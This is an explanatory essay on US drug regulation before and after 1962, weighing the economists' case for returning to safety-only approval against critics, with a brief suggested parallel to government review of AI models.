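# Approving drugs on safety alone, as before 1962, and the case for limiting AI review to catastrophic risks

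## What US law required of new drugs before and after 1962

A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates medicines, has approved it. From 1938 to 1962, Congress required companies to show only that a new drug was safe, a rule called safety-only approval. Since 1962, it has also required them to give substantial evidence that the drug works for the uses on its label, a rule called the efficacy requirement.

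The economists Alex Tabarrok and Daniel Klein want to drop the efficacy requirement and return to approving drugs on safety alone. Governments that want to examine AI models before release could adopt a similar rule, blocking a model only for a short list of severe dangers and leaving buyers to judge its quality. Both ideas depend on how safety-only approval worked in practice and what Congress changed in 1962.

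### The Elixir deaths and the 1938 Act

Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, the FDA regulated medicines after they went on sale. It could seize a drug that was adulterated or falsely labeled, but it could not stop a drug merely because it was harmful. Companies did not have to test a drug before selling it.

In the autumn of 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of a valuable new drug against infections. The solvent was diethylene glycol, a poisonous relative of antifreeze. The law professor David Cavers reports in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that the company's pharmacist checked the mixture only for appearance, flavor and fragrance. Animal tests or a look at the published literature would have revealed the danger. According to the FDA, 107 people died, many of them children. FDA inspectors recovered all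 but about six of the 240 gallons distributed, but their only legal ground for seizing the product was that it was misbranded. An "elixir" is properly a solution in alcohol, and this one contained none.

By then, Congress had been arguing for more than four years over a replacement for the 1906 Act. Cavers helped draft the first bill in 1933, and he and his colleagues left out a licensing system for drugs, which he thought politically impossible and perhaps beyond the science of the day. He concedes that the disaster could well have happened even if Congress had passed one of the earlier bills. Under those bills, the FDA could have seized the Elixir as dangerous only once it was on sale. The deaths led directly to a new section, 505, which required companies to submit evidence of a drug's safety before selling it. President Roosevelt signed the Act on June 25, 1938.

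### How an application went through

A company first had to decide whether its product was a "new drug", which under the Act meant a drug that qualified experts did not generally recognize as safe for its intended use. If it was, the company filed a new drug application. Cavers sets out the contents:

- full reports of the investigations into the drug's safety
- a list of its components and a statement of its composition
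- a description of the methods, facilities and controls used in making it
- samples, where the government required them
- the proposed labeling

Nothing on the list concerned whether the drug worked.

Unless the government refused the application, it took effect 60 days after filing, and the company could start selling the drug without the FDA having to declare it safe. The Secretary of Agriculture, whose department then housed the FDA, could postpone the date to as late as 180 days after filing if officials needed more time to study the application. To refuse it, the Secretary had to hold a hearing and find at least one of four things: the safety tests were inadequate; the tests showed the drug to be unsafe, or failed to show that it was safe; the manufacturing process could not keep the drug up to standard; or there was too little information to judge the drug's safety.

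Under this arrangement, the company had to prove safety, because officials could refuse a drug on weak evidence without showing that it did harm. But officials had to act before the deadline, and if they missed it, the drug could be sold. Senator Royal Copeland, the main sponsor of the reform, had introduced a separate, stricter bill under which no new drug could be sold until the Secretary had issued a notice finding it "not unsafe". The Senate passed that bill in May 1938, but the version that became law came from the House and included the time limit.

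Before 1962, the FDA could judge a new drug application only on safety, even when it doubted the evidence that the drug worked. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning recommended its drug Lutrexin for premature labor, threatened miscarriage and painful menstruation. As the Supreme Court recounted in *Weinberger v. Hynson* (1973), the FDA told the company that its studies were too poorly controlled to support these claims, and urged it not to promote the drug for threatened or repeated miscarriage. The agency still let the application take effect in 1952. Between 1938 and 1962, it allowed 9,457 applications to take effect. Companies also sold thousands of close copies of those drugs without applying, on the theory that experts already recognized them as safe.

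The 1938 Act still banned false or misleading labels, and the government could seize a mislabeled drug, ask a court to stop its sale or prosecute the seller. But the government had to prove its case in court while the drug was on the market. FDA historians add that a separate law gave control of drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission. A company could therefore keep its label modest and make bolder claims in magazine advertisements, which the FDA did not regulate.

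### Judgments about benefit under the safety-only rule

The FDA considered the efficacy of some drugs even before 1962. In *United States v. Rutherford*, a Supreme Court case about the supposed cancer remedy Laetrile, Justice Thurgood Marshall (1979) cited a Senate committee report from 1962, written while the old rule was still in force. According to the committee, the FDA already required a drug to be shown effective if it was for a life-threatening disease, or if it had occasional serious or lethal side effects and "only its usefulness would justify the risks involved in its use". Abraham Ribicoff, the cabinet secretary then responsible for the FDA, had testified similarly about drugs for diseases such as cancer. Marshall also cited a 1941 statement by the head of the FDA's drug division for the principle that a drug counts as safe when the expected benefit justifies the risk.

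There are two reasons for this practice. First, almost every strong medicine harms some patients, so a reviewer who looked only at harm would have to reject most chemotherapy. Second, a harmless substance can kill a patient who takes it in place of a treatment that works. The drafters of the 1938 Act knew this. Cavers describes Banbar, a horsetail extract sold to diabetics, and points out that taking it instead of insulin would kill a patient as surely as poison would.

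Marshall assembled this history while defending the FDA's authority, so he had reason to stress its continuity. But the Senate report and Ribicoff's testimony predate his case by well over a decade, and the FDA's own historian gives a similar account. The practice had limits, since the agency let Lutrexin through even though it doubted the evidence that the drug worked. In effect, the FDA weighed benefit when the drug or the disease was gravely dangerous, and left the question to doctors and patients for most other drugs.

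### Thalidomide

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell the sedative thalidomide under the brand name Kevadon. A German firm had introduced the drug in the 1950s, and companies sold it in more than 40 countries. It seemed to carry almost no risk of overdose, and some doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness.

The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had joined the agency about a month before. John Swann, the agency's historian, tells the story in the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. Kelsey found that the clinical reports read more like testimonials than research. She also wanted data on long-term toxicity, because people would take a sedative for long periods. The application would take effect automatically unless she responded within 60 days, so she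 returned it as incomplete before the deadline and asked for more evidence. Merrell sent more material, complained to her superior and threatened to go to the head of the agency, but her superiors backed her.

Early in 1961 Kelsey learned from a British medical journal that thalidomide had been linked to peripheral neuritis, a painful nerve condition in the hands and feet. During the war she had studied how drugs pass from mother to fetus, and she asked Merrell to show that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Nobody had yet connected it with birth defects. A pediatrician in Germany and a gynecologist in Australia did so independently late that year, after clusters of babies were born with hands growing from their shoulders or feet from their hips. The German company withdrew the drug at once. Merrell formally withdrew its application in March 1962. Swann puts the number of affected births worldwide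 at 8,000 to 10,000, with an unknown number of stillbirths.

Kelsey used the powers of the 1938 Act to stop thalidomide. She objected that the safety tests were inadequate and the information insufficient, which match two of the Act's four grounds for refusal. An efficacy requirement would have added little, since thalidomide appeared to work well as a sedative.

Thalidomide still reached Americans without approval. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, explains that under the old rules a company could freely send an unapproved drug to qualified investigators as long as it labeled the drug as investigational. The FDA had assumed that Merrell was working with a few dozen doctors, but more than 1,000 had received thalidomide. They gave it to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients, over 600 of them pregnant. The FDA's historian counts about 17 affected births in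 the United States. About ten resulted from this supposed research, and in the rest the parents had brought the drug from abroad. The American cases exposed a gap in the control of drug trials, which had little to do with whether a company should have to prove efficacy before selling a drug.

### How a safety scandal produced an efficacy rule

The efficacy rule came out of hearings on drug prices that Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee, chairman of the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, opened in 1959. Witnesses described enormous markups and misleading advertisements, and a former company executive said that some of the products did not work. In 1961 Kefauver introduced a bill on drug prices, patents and testing. The industry, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed it, the White House gave it no early support, and it stalled.

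Kefauver's staff gave Kelsey's story to *The Washington Post*, which put it on the front page in July 1962. President Kennedy warned the public about thalidomide in August and gave Kelsey a medal. He signed the amended bill on October 10. By then Congress had removed Kefauver's original price controls, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, but kept much of the rest and added some new provisions.

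The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in his history of the FDA that the agency and its allies in Congress drove both the 1938 and the 1962 reforms and used the two disasters to win them. A former FDA official, reviewing the book in the magazine Asterisk, points to the timing of the leak and the FDA's part in drafting the 1962 legislation. Carpenter's argument fits 1962 well but 1938 less well, at least on approval before sale, because Cavers and the officials who drafted the original bill had left that power out and Congress added it only after people had died.

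The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the related criticism that the public believes thalidomide led to stricter safety rules, when the main changes concerned efficacy and the FDA had already regulated drug safety for more than twenty years. This is correct about the best-known part of the law, but it leaves out other parts that dealt directly with how thalidomide had reached American patients.

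### What the 1962 amendments changed

The new law, the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, is often called the Kefauver-Harris amendments after its two chief sponsors. Four of its changes matter most here.

**Proof of efficacy.** The FDA must refuse a drug if there is "a lack of substantial evidence" that it will have the effect its maker claims under the conditions of use on the label. Congress defined substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly conclude that the drug works as claimed. A company need not show that its drug is better than those already on sale. Congress did not mention randomization, which means assigning patients to the drug or to a comparison group by chance. The FDA later issued regulations that called for a written plan, steps to reduce bias and a comparison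 with a control group, and that ruled out uncontrolled studies as the sole basis for approval. Congress also allowed the FDA to withdraw a drug for lack of efficacy, and after a two-year grace period the agency could do so for most of the drugs it had cleared since 1938.

Since 1962, a company has been allowed to sell a new drug only after the FDA approves it. The agency has 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, unless the two agree on a longer period. The old law had also allowed the government up to 180 days, so the larger change was that a drug could no longer go on the market simply because officials had not acted. The approval requirement is close to what Copeland had proposed in 1937.

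**Control over human trials.** Congress authorized the FDA to require reports of animal and other laboratory tests before a company gave a new drug to people. The agency could also require each investigator to sign an agreement to supervise the patients and not pass the drug on to other doctors, and could demand records of the results. The law itself required investigators to tell patients that a drug was experimental and obtain their consent, but it left a wide exception for cases where the investigator thought consent "not feasible" or against the patient's interests.

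In 1962, Congress moved the regulation of prescription drug advertising from the Federal Trade Commission to the FDA. Each advertisement had to include the drug's established name in type at least half as large as the brand name, its formula, and a brief summary of its side effects, its effectiveness and the conditions in which patients should not take it. Companies needed advance approval for their advertisements only in extraordinary circumstances.

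The same statute also required drug makers to follow good manufacturing practice, register their factories and report on patients' experience with approved drugs. It widened the FDA's inspection powers and let the Secretary suspend a drug immediately if it posed an "imminent hazard" to public health.

Congress could have passed most of these provisions separately. The controls on trials, for instance, would have limited the spread of thalidomide even without an efficacy requirement. But Congress enacted all the provisions together. The efficacy requirement and the end of approval by default applied from October 10, 1962, and the sections on trials and manufacturing from May 1, 1963. In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977), the economists Henry Grabowski and John Vernon put the average review before the change at about seven months and treat the new rules on efficacy, clinical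 research and advertising as one shift toward stricter regulation. A simple comparison of the drug industry before and after 1962 measures the combined effect of these changes and cannot show how much of it came from the efficacy requirement.

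## Tabarrok and Klein's case for dropping the efficacy requirement, and the replies

Tabarrok and Klein make their case on a website, FDAReview.org, and in several papers. Their first preference goes well beyond a return to the law before 1962. They would repeal every form of approval before sale, including proof of safety, and leave the certifying of drugs to private bodies and the punishment of negligence to the courts. Because they expect change to come slowly, if at all, they also list partial reforms that they think would improve on current policy. These include:

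- split labels, on which a company could print claims the FDA has approved beside others marked "Not FDA Approved"
- competing private certifiers, which would oversee a drug's trials and recommend approval, leaving the FDA 90 days to object
- mutual recognition, so that a drug approved in a country such as Britain could go on sale in the United States at once
- voluntary certification, under which a company could sell a drug without FDA approval if the label said so
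- safety-only approval

They call the last of these a "splendid reform" and expect it to bring more drugs to market, especially for rare diseases, sooner and at lower prices. *Quotations*, a collection of published judgments on the same website, counts 35 economists who favor loosening the approval of drugs or medical devices and three who dissent, though many of the 35 want something milder than safety-only approval. The Nobel laureate Gary Becker did ask for safety-only approval, keeping "a reasonable safety standard" and dropping the other requirements.

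Part of the case is historical and depends on how many useful drugs the 1962 law delayed or prevented. The rest concerns the incentives of FDA officials and how doctors prescribe drugs already on sale.

### Why officials might refuse too much

A drug regulator can err by approving a harmful drug or by blocking or delaying a good one. In *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, Tabarrok and Klein argue that the press and Congress punish officials for the first mistake and almost never for the second. If an approved drug kills a child, reporters interview the parents and blame falls on the officials who approved it. But if a child dies because the FDA is still reviewing a drug that would have saved them, the parents may never learn that the drug exists.

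Former officials have said much the same. Alexander Schmidt told the Senate in 1974, when he was head of the FDA, that the agency could not find a single congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug, while hearings to criticize approvals had been too frequent to count. Henry Miller led the FDA team that reviewed genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but would not sign. If anything went wrong, he said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly." Kennedy's medal for Frances Kelsey also fits the pattern, since it rewarded her for holding a drug back.

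Tabarrok and Klein add that people tend to notice wrong approvals, because patients fall ill, doctors complain and lawyers sue, but wrong refusals produce no such evidence. They conclude that a reform could let through more harmful drugs, cause hundreds of extra deaths and still be worth having if it saved thousands of other patients.

The asymmetry is real, but it can change. AIDS activists pressed the FDA to release drugs faster, and it did. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that fund the agency's reviewers, and reviews have become quicker. Tabarrok and Klein accept that the fees reduced wrong refusals without raising the share of drugs later withdrawn. By October 2025 some critics were complaining that the FDA approved drugs too readily. In *Written Testimony of Reshma Ramachandran* (2025), a Yale physician told a Senate committee that the FDA had approved drugs whose main trials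 missed one or more of their primary goals, and had left some on the market after follow-up studies failed.

Another problem is that officials' fear of blame is a better argument for taking away the FDA's veto altogether than for safety-only approval. An official who reviewed only safety would still be blamed for a harmful drug but not for a delayed one. The economist Sam Peltzman, whose work Tabarrok and Klein rely on, thought the pre-1962 safety rule was already biased against patients in this way.

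The argument could also justify a lower standard of proof where delay does the most harm. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* cites a calculation for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly. The usual statistical test gives a useless drug a 2.5 percent chance of passing. Once the harm of approving a useless drug is weighed against the harm of rejecting an effective one, the best threshold for this disease is roughly 24 to 28 percent, according to the calculation. The FDA could adopt such a threshold and still review whether drugs work.

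### The argument from off-label prescribing

Once a drug is on sale, doctors may prescribe it for uses not on its label, which is called off-label use. Tabarrok (2000), in *Assessing the FDA via the Anomaly of Off-Label Drug Prescribing*, treats this practice as an existing example of medicine without an efficacy requirement.

Tabarrok starts from how companies test drugs. Phase I trials look for toxicity in healthy volunteers, and phases II and III test whether the drug works in patients. The antibiotic amoxicillin passed all three as a treatment for respiratory infections. In 1982 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren discovered a bacterium in the stomachs of ulcer patients that doctors now believe causes most ulcers. Doctors then began prescribing amoxicillin for ulcers without waiting for the FDA to approve that use, and nobody had to repeat phases II and III. Tabarrok concludes that the pre-1962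 rule in effect governs off-label uses, while the stricter rule that replaced it governs uses on the label.

Doctors rely heavily on the freedom to prescribe drugs off-label. A 1991 government study found that 56 percent of cancer patients had received a drug off-label, and a survey of AIDS patients found that 81 percent had. Experts estimated the share among child patients at 80 to 90 percent. By 2000, 23 states required insurers to pay for at least some off-label prescriptions, often only if a standard reference work recognized the use.

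Tabarrok argues that the system also works well, because doctors learn about new uses from journals and colleagues, and expert panels record the accepted ones in those reference works. The economist J. Howard Beales found that one of them, the *U.S. Pharmacopoeia Drug Information*, listed new uses on average two and a half years before the FDA approved them. This is good evidence of delay but weaker evidence that the listings are accurate, because the average includes only uses that the FDA eventually approved and so leaves out any that turned out to be worthless.

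The last step of Tabarrok and Klein's argument, in *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, is that anyone who wants proof of efficacy for a drug's first use should also want it for later uses, and anyone who accepts off-label prescribing should drop the requirement for the first use. Almost nobody wants to ban off-label prescribing, so they think the requirement should be dropped.

The present rule does produce odd results. In the 1970s, large studies suggested that alprenolol, a heart drug sold abroad, could greatly reduce deaths after a heart attack. American doctors could not prescribe it because the FDA had not approved it for any use, but they could prescribe its close relative propranolol for the same patients because the FDA had approved that drug for other conditions.

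In *Do Off-Label Drug Practices Argue Against FDA Efficacy Requirements?*, Klein and Tabarrok (2008) presented the dilemma to about 500 physicians in an online survey. Almost all opposed efficacy requirements for off-label uses, yet most wanted to keep them for first uses. They then asked the physicians whether those two answers were inconsistent, and received hundreds of written comments. In a 2003 working-paper version, they had described the method as a way to test an argument by "structured conversations with experts". They raise the possibility that many of the doctors simply preferred whatever rule already existed.

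### What the first approval contributes

The dilemma makes the doctors' position look harder to defend than it is. A drug prescribed off-label has already passed efficacy trials for one use. Those trials give doctors information on doses and side effects in sick people, which a phase I trial in healthy volunteers cannot provide. Peltzman, who thinks the requirement has been a disaster, concedes that the extra testing "catches some that are dangerous as well". Doctors might know much less about a new drug approved on safety alone than about an old drug prescribed for a new use.

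Evidence of efficacy can also carry over. Trials had already shown that amoxicillin cured bacterial infections when researchers discovered that ulcers usually involved such an infection. Doctors who then prescribed it for ulcers were relying on a proven effect. Some off-label uses are less closely related to the approved use, but few involve a drug that has never been shown to work for anything.

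Tabarrok's own account of costs suggests another reason to treat a drug's first use differently from its later, off-label uses. Many off-label uses involve drugs whose patents have expired or soon will, so no company would recover the cost of new trials. If Congress required proof of efficacy for each of those uses, many would disappear from medicine. The maker of a new drug usually has years of patent protection ahead and therefore a strong reason to pay for trials. Requiring proof for the first use but not for later ones is thus consistent, although this does not show that the first proof is worth its cost.

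Off-label prescribing can also do harm. Legal scholars who want to restrict it argue that dangerous side effects are more common with it than with approved uses, though they would not restrict uses supported by good evidence. In 1996 William Schultz, a senior FDA official, told the Senate that doctors were giving heart attack survivors calcium channel blockers, which had no known benefit for those without symptoms, instead of beta-blockers, which reduced deaths by 25 to 30 percent. He thought the practice probably caused thousands of deaths a year. Tabarrok answers that doctors lacked information, and that the makers of beta-blockers would have supplied it if the FDA had let both sides advertise. If he is right, the existing network of journals and experts had failed to correct the practice.

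Tabarrok has a better answer on fen-phen, a combination of diet drugs that doctors prescribed off-label in the 1990s. In 1997 the Mayo Clinic reported 24 cases of heart-valve disease among women taking it. The suspected ingredients were fenfluramine, which the FDA had approved in 1973, and a close relative. Efficacy trials had not revealed the danger, and he reasonably says that the FDA could not test every combination of drugs in use.

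### Why safety depends on benefit

A second objection is that reviewers cannot judge whether a drug is safe enough by looking only at the deaths it causes, because that also depends on what the drug treats and whether it works. Suppose a drug kills 10 of every 1,000 patients who take it. If it treats a cancer that would otherwise kill 600 of them within a year, and it prevents 200 of those deaths, it saves a net 190 lives. If it treats headaches, 10 patients die for relief that other pills provide at far less risk. If it is meant for the cancer but does nothing, it still kills 10 patients, and all 1,000 may have given up a better treatment to take it.

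Lynch, Zettler and colleagues (2025), in *The Dangers of Decoupling Safety and Effectiveness in Drug Approval*, rest much of their case on this point. They argue that no risk is acceptable in a drug that does not work, as Craven (2025) reports in *Experts warn against decoupling safety and effectiveness from FDA approval*. One of their examples is thalidomide, which the FDA approved for leprosy in the late 1990s and for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in the mid-2000s. The drug was as dangerous to a fetus as before, but that danger could now be weighed against its benefit in treating a serious disease. They doubt that it could have passed a test of safety alone.

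Tabarrok concedes the general point in a footnote, noting that the FDA might approve a drug for cancer and refuse one with the same side effects for athlete's foot. He objects that the balance also differs from person to person. A college professor and a star athlete with the same disease may reasonably choose different treatments, and a single FDA decision cannot suit both. But this too is an argument against any veto, including one based on safety.

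Charles Hooper, a consultant to life-science companies, and the economist David Henderson have argued for safety-only approval in a series of newspaper articles. In the comments on one article (Hooper and Henderson 2020), a reader asked how anyone could judge safety without knowing what a drug cured. Henderson replied that the FDA had done so for 24 years, "so somehow they figured it out." According to the 1962 Senate report, however, the agency had also weighed benefit in the gravest cases. Returning to the actual pre-1962 practice would therefore keep some form of efficacy test for much of cancer medicine and lift it mainly for milder drugs. Compared with dropping the requirement entirely, this would put fewer patients at risk of serious harm but give less relief to the dying patients whom reformers most often cite.

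### Whether doctors can see what works

Hooper and Henderson call the FDA's finding of efficacy "largely duplicative" because, they argue, doctors have to experiment anyway. In one trial, the cancer drug Keytruda shrank or destroyed tumors in only 34 percent of melanoma patients. A patient cannot learn from the FDA's approval whether he will be among them, so he has to try the drug.

This works best where the effect is large and visible. Advanced tumors seldom shrink without treatment, so a doctor who sees one vanish has some reason to credit the drug. With most diseases, the doctor cannot know what would have happened without the drug. A former biotech analyst made this objection in a comment on a blog post by Henderson (2020). If 1,000 patients take a drug and 10 recover, he wrote, nobody can say whether the drug cured them or they would have recovered anyway. Adding more patients does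 not solve the problem unless there is a similar group who did not take the drug. His example was hydroxychloroquine, which looked promising against Covid-19 in early French reports but mostly showed no benefit in controlled trials.

Tabarrok himself recounts a worse case from heart medicine. In the late 1980s doctors widely prescribed encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, and many researchers expected them to prevent cardiac arrest, but in 1989 a controlled trial found that they caused it. Some 800,000 people were then taking these or closely related drugs. When one of these patients died, the death looked to the doctor like the result of heart disease. Tabarrok tells the story to argue that off-label prescribing was not to blame, and he is right that the FDA had approved the drugs and that they killed patients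 even in approved uses. But it took a trial to reveal the harm, which doctors had not recognized from their experience prescribing the drugs.

The FDA had relied on a surrogate, a measurement that is supposed to predict whether patients will live longer or feel better. It still does this under a program called accelerated approval, which requires the company to run a confirmatory trial later. The results of these trials give some idea of how often promising early evidence misleads. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* describes two failures. In 2008 the FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer because it slowed tumor growth. The agency revoked that approval in 2011 because the later trial did not show that women lived longer and the drug had life-threatening side effects. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, stayed on sale from 2011 to 2023, although its confirmatory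 trial had found no meaningful benefit.

The wider record is mixed. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* covers 57 non-cancer drug uses that the FDA approved under the program between 1992 and 2018. One in five confirmatory trials failed to meet the agency's requirements. But three-quarters of the uses later won regular approval, and patients got those treatments about four and a half years sooner because of the program. Reformers can fairly cite that earlier access. However, every one of these drugs had shown some sign of working before it went on sale, which safety-only approval would not require.

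### Who would run the trials

Tabarrok and Klein want testing to continue. They expect companies to seek a seal of approval from the FDA or a private certifier because it would help sell their drugs, much as makers of electrical goods pay Underwriters Laboratories to certify theirs. Hooper adds that a company will pay for a trial whenever the information is worth more than it costs. For example, a bladder cancer drug that cut recurrence from 60 to 20 percent would sell far better with trial results to prove it.

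Lynch and colleagues argue that a company that suspects its drug does not work has little reason to finish a study that could end sales once it is earning money from the drug. Patients also become harder to recruit, since few will accept a chance of receiving a placebo if their doctor can prescribe the drug. Companies often delay or poorly design the follow-up studies that the law already requires.

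F. M. Scherer, an economist in Tabarrok and Klein's collection, shares part of this worry. He writes that "meager testing was the norm" before thalidomide, and that without regulation companies might test too little. He asks why the government does not require proper trials, make companies publish the results, and then let doctors decide. This would keep the evidence from trials and remove the government's veto, but companies would still pay much of the testing cost that Tabarrok and Klein want to cut.

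Evaluating the evidence also takes work. Ramachandran told the Senate that insurers, guideline writers and individual doctors all rely on the FDA's assessment. *The Tip of the Iceberg* (2017) describes the benefit of the approval system as a collective finding of which drugs are safe and effective, to be weighed against the wider access patients would have without it. Private reference works might replace that finding, as they do for off-label uses, but their editors can now draw on many trials that companies ran because the FDA required them.

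### The dispute since 2025

In *Deregulation Can Make Medications Cheaper*, published in *The Wall Street Journal* in October 2025, Hooper and Steiner urged that the FDA regulate only safety, and promised more innovation at lower cost. Hooper and Henderson repeated the call in the same newspaper on June 2, 2026. They described medicine as a "matchmaking exercise" in which doctors find the right drug for each patient by trial and error.

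Lachman Consultants, a firm that follows drug regulation, replied that patients could spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on a drug that did nothing, and that insurers would probably refuse to pay for it. If they did refuse, insurers would become the new judges of efficacy, and many patients would gain a legal right to drugs they could not afford. The firm also pointed to existing ways around the requirement. The federal Right to Try Act lets some patients with life-threatening illnesses take experimental drugs, though Lynch and colleagues stress that companies are not allowed to sell them commercially.

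Only Congress can abolish the efficacy requirement, but the FDA has some freedom in deciding how much evidence satisfies it. For decades it generally asked for two successful trials. BioPharma Dive reported that in February 2026 the agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, and his deputy Vinay Prasad announced that one would normally be enough. About two-thirds of the new drugs approved in 2024 already rested on a single main trial, up from less than a third in 2011. Richard Pazdur, who had long run the agency's cancer center, gave the move to one trial as one of his reasons for leaving, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

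## What the 1962 law cost and what it prevented

Most of the historical case against the 1962 law goes back to a study Sam Peltzman published in 1973. He tried to estimate how many new chemical entities, meaning drugs with an active compound not previously sold, companies would have introduced if Congress had left the 1938 rules unchanged.

Peltzman fitted a statistical model of new drug introductions to data from 1948 to 1962. According to *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, the most important of its three variables was the size of the prescription drug market two years earlier. A large market gives companies a reason to spend on research, and before 1962 a new drug took about two years to develop. The model closely matched the actual figures up to 1962, so Peltzman used it to forecast later years. It predicted about 41 new chemical entities a year, but companies introduced about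 16. He attributed the whole gap to the law, which meant 25 fewer drugs a year, or about 60 percent below the forecast.

Peltzman then estimated what the change cost in consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would be willing to pay and what they actually pay. Seidman, in *Protection or Overprotection in Drug Regulation?*, reports that consumers saved roughly $100 million a year by spending less on ineffective drugs. But they lost $300 million to $400 million because they had fewer new drugs and less information about them, and about $50 million because weaker competition raised prices. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, quotes Peltzman comparing the net cost to a 5 to 10 percent tax on all prescriptions.

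### Why fewer new drugs appeared

The number of new drugs fell after the 1962 law, but many economists and officials have disputed Peltzman's explanation. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas point out in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that his model included only the demand for drugs, so he would have counted anything else that made research harder after 1962 as an effect of the law.

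Research opportunities may have been running out after the rapid discoveries of the 1950s. Alexander Schmidt argued this as head of the FDA, noting that the number of new drugs was also falling in Britain, France and Germany. The economist Martin Baily tested the idea by relating new drugs to research spending, using the number of recent discoveries to approximate how depleted opportunities were. He found that both depletion and regulation mattered. When Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data, the effect of depletion was no longer statistically significant. This hardly settles the matter, because a count of past drugs is a crude measure of how much remains to be found.

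Thalidomide might also have changed behavior without the law. The economist Stanley Lebergott argued that doctors and companies would have become warier of new drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Toxicology was also becoming more sophisticated and expensive, and companies had their own reasons to use it, including fear of lawsuits. Applications had been getting longer for years. Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938, 430 pages for one in 1958 and about 72,000 for an anesthetic in 1968.

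The FDA replied to Peltzman that the decline had begun before 1962 and that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same. The first point is true, but Peltzman had allowed for it by modeling how companies responded to the growth of the market. The second is doubtful. New chemical entities introduced between 1957 and 1961 made up 20 percent of drug sales at the end of that period, while those introduced between 1967 and 1971 made up 5.5 percent. If companies had given up only trivial drugs, the share should not have fallen so far.

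Britain provides a better test. In 1963 it began reviewing the safety of new drugs before sale, but it did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971. For about eight years it therefore had something close to safety-only approval, while its companies faced the same scientific difficulties as American ones and the same memories of thalidomide. Grabowski and colleagues compared how many new chemical entities each country's industry discovered and introduced for every million dollars of research spending, in constant 1963 dollars:

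| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

By the late 1960s productivity had fallen about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Grabowski and colleagues assumed that without the 1962 law American productivity would have fallen as fast as British productivity, and attributed only the additional decline to regulation. They estimated that regulation multiplied the cost of each new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, accounting for more than a third of the total increase. They considered this an underestimate, because stricter rules in both countries probably caused some of the British decline. However, they had British figures for only two years before 1962.

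This is better evidence than Peltzman's forecast, and it still suggests that the law substantially damaged innovation. But British productivity fell by about two-thirds under a rule close to safety-only approval, so Congress probably could not have preserved the boom of the 1950s by declining to require proof of efficacy. After Britain tightened its law in 1971, productivity fell again, by more than half, which fits the view that regulation caused part of the decline.

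None of these figures separates the effect of the efficacy requirement from the effects of the other 1962 changes, such as the FDA's control over human trials. Wardell's *More Regulation or Better Therapies?* describes a trial that the drug company Squibb proposed in 1969 to find out whether aspirin prevented second heart attacks. An FDA reviewer demanded more animal studies and all the world's literature on aspirin, and Squibb gave up. The government began its own trial five years later, at a cost of $16 million. The FDA's power over trials had prevented Squibb from gathering evidence of efficacy.

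Wardell, a pharmacologist who spent years documenting the FDA's delays, still calls the efficacy requirement "in itself reasonable". He blames the delays on how officials applied it, for example by demanding two American trials when good foreign ones already existed. Seidman reports that the FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, largely because one man could block them. The agency then reorganized, and approvals resumed under the same law.

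### Whether the market had kept out ineffective drugs

A drop in new drugs would matter less if the missing drugs did not work. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been misleading doctors before 1962, doctors would have bought too much of a new drug at first and less after seeing it fail. He compared demand for new drugs soon after launch with demand four years later and found little difference. Ratings he examined from hospitals, state welfare agencies and the American Medical Association also suggested that fewer than 10 percent of new chemical entities were ineffective, both before and after the law.

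Older drugs look much worse in the FDA's own review. In the Drug Efficacy Study, which ran from 1966 to 1969, panels of the National Research Council assessed drugs that the FDA had cleared on safety alone. By 1984, the FDA had found 2,225 of the 3,443 products effective and 1,051, or about 31 percent, not effective, with decisions on the other 167 still pending.

The two results differ partly because Peltzman and the FDA counted different things. Peltzman's data show about 42 new chemical entities and nearly 300 other new drugs a year between 1951 and 1962. The other new drugs combined older compounds or sold them under new brand names. A useless combination of two old drugs would count against the market in the FDA's review, but it would not appear among Peltzman's new chemical entities. His estimate of wasted spending also gives more weight to drugs that sold well, whereas the FDA counted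 every product equally.

The standard of proof differed as well. Some older products may have worked but failed the FDA's review because nobody had run well-controlled studies of them.

Peltzman's test of demand has a more basic weakness, because it depends on doctors being able to learn from experience which drugs work. At a Senate hearing in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson asked him whether he thought market demand determined a drug's scientific value. Peltzman said no, but that if a drug had scientific merit, "somebody ought to be buying it". But doctors also prescribe drugs without merit, as they did with the heart drugs encainide and flecainide.

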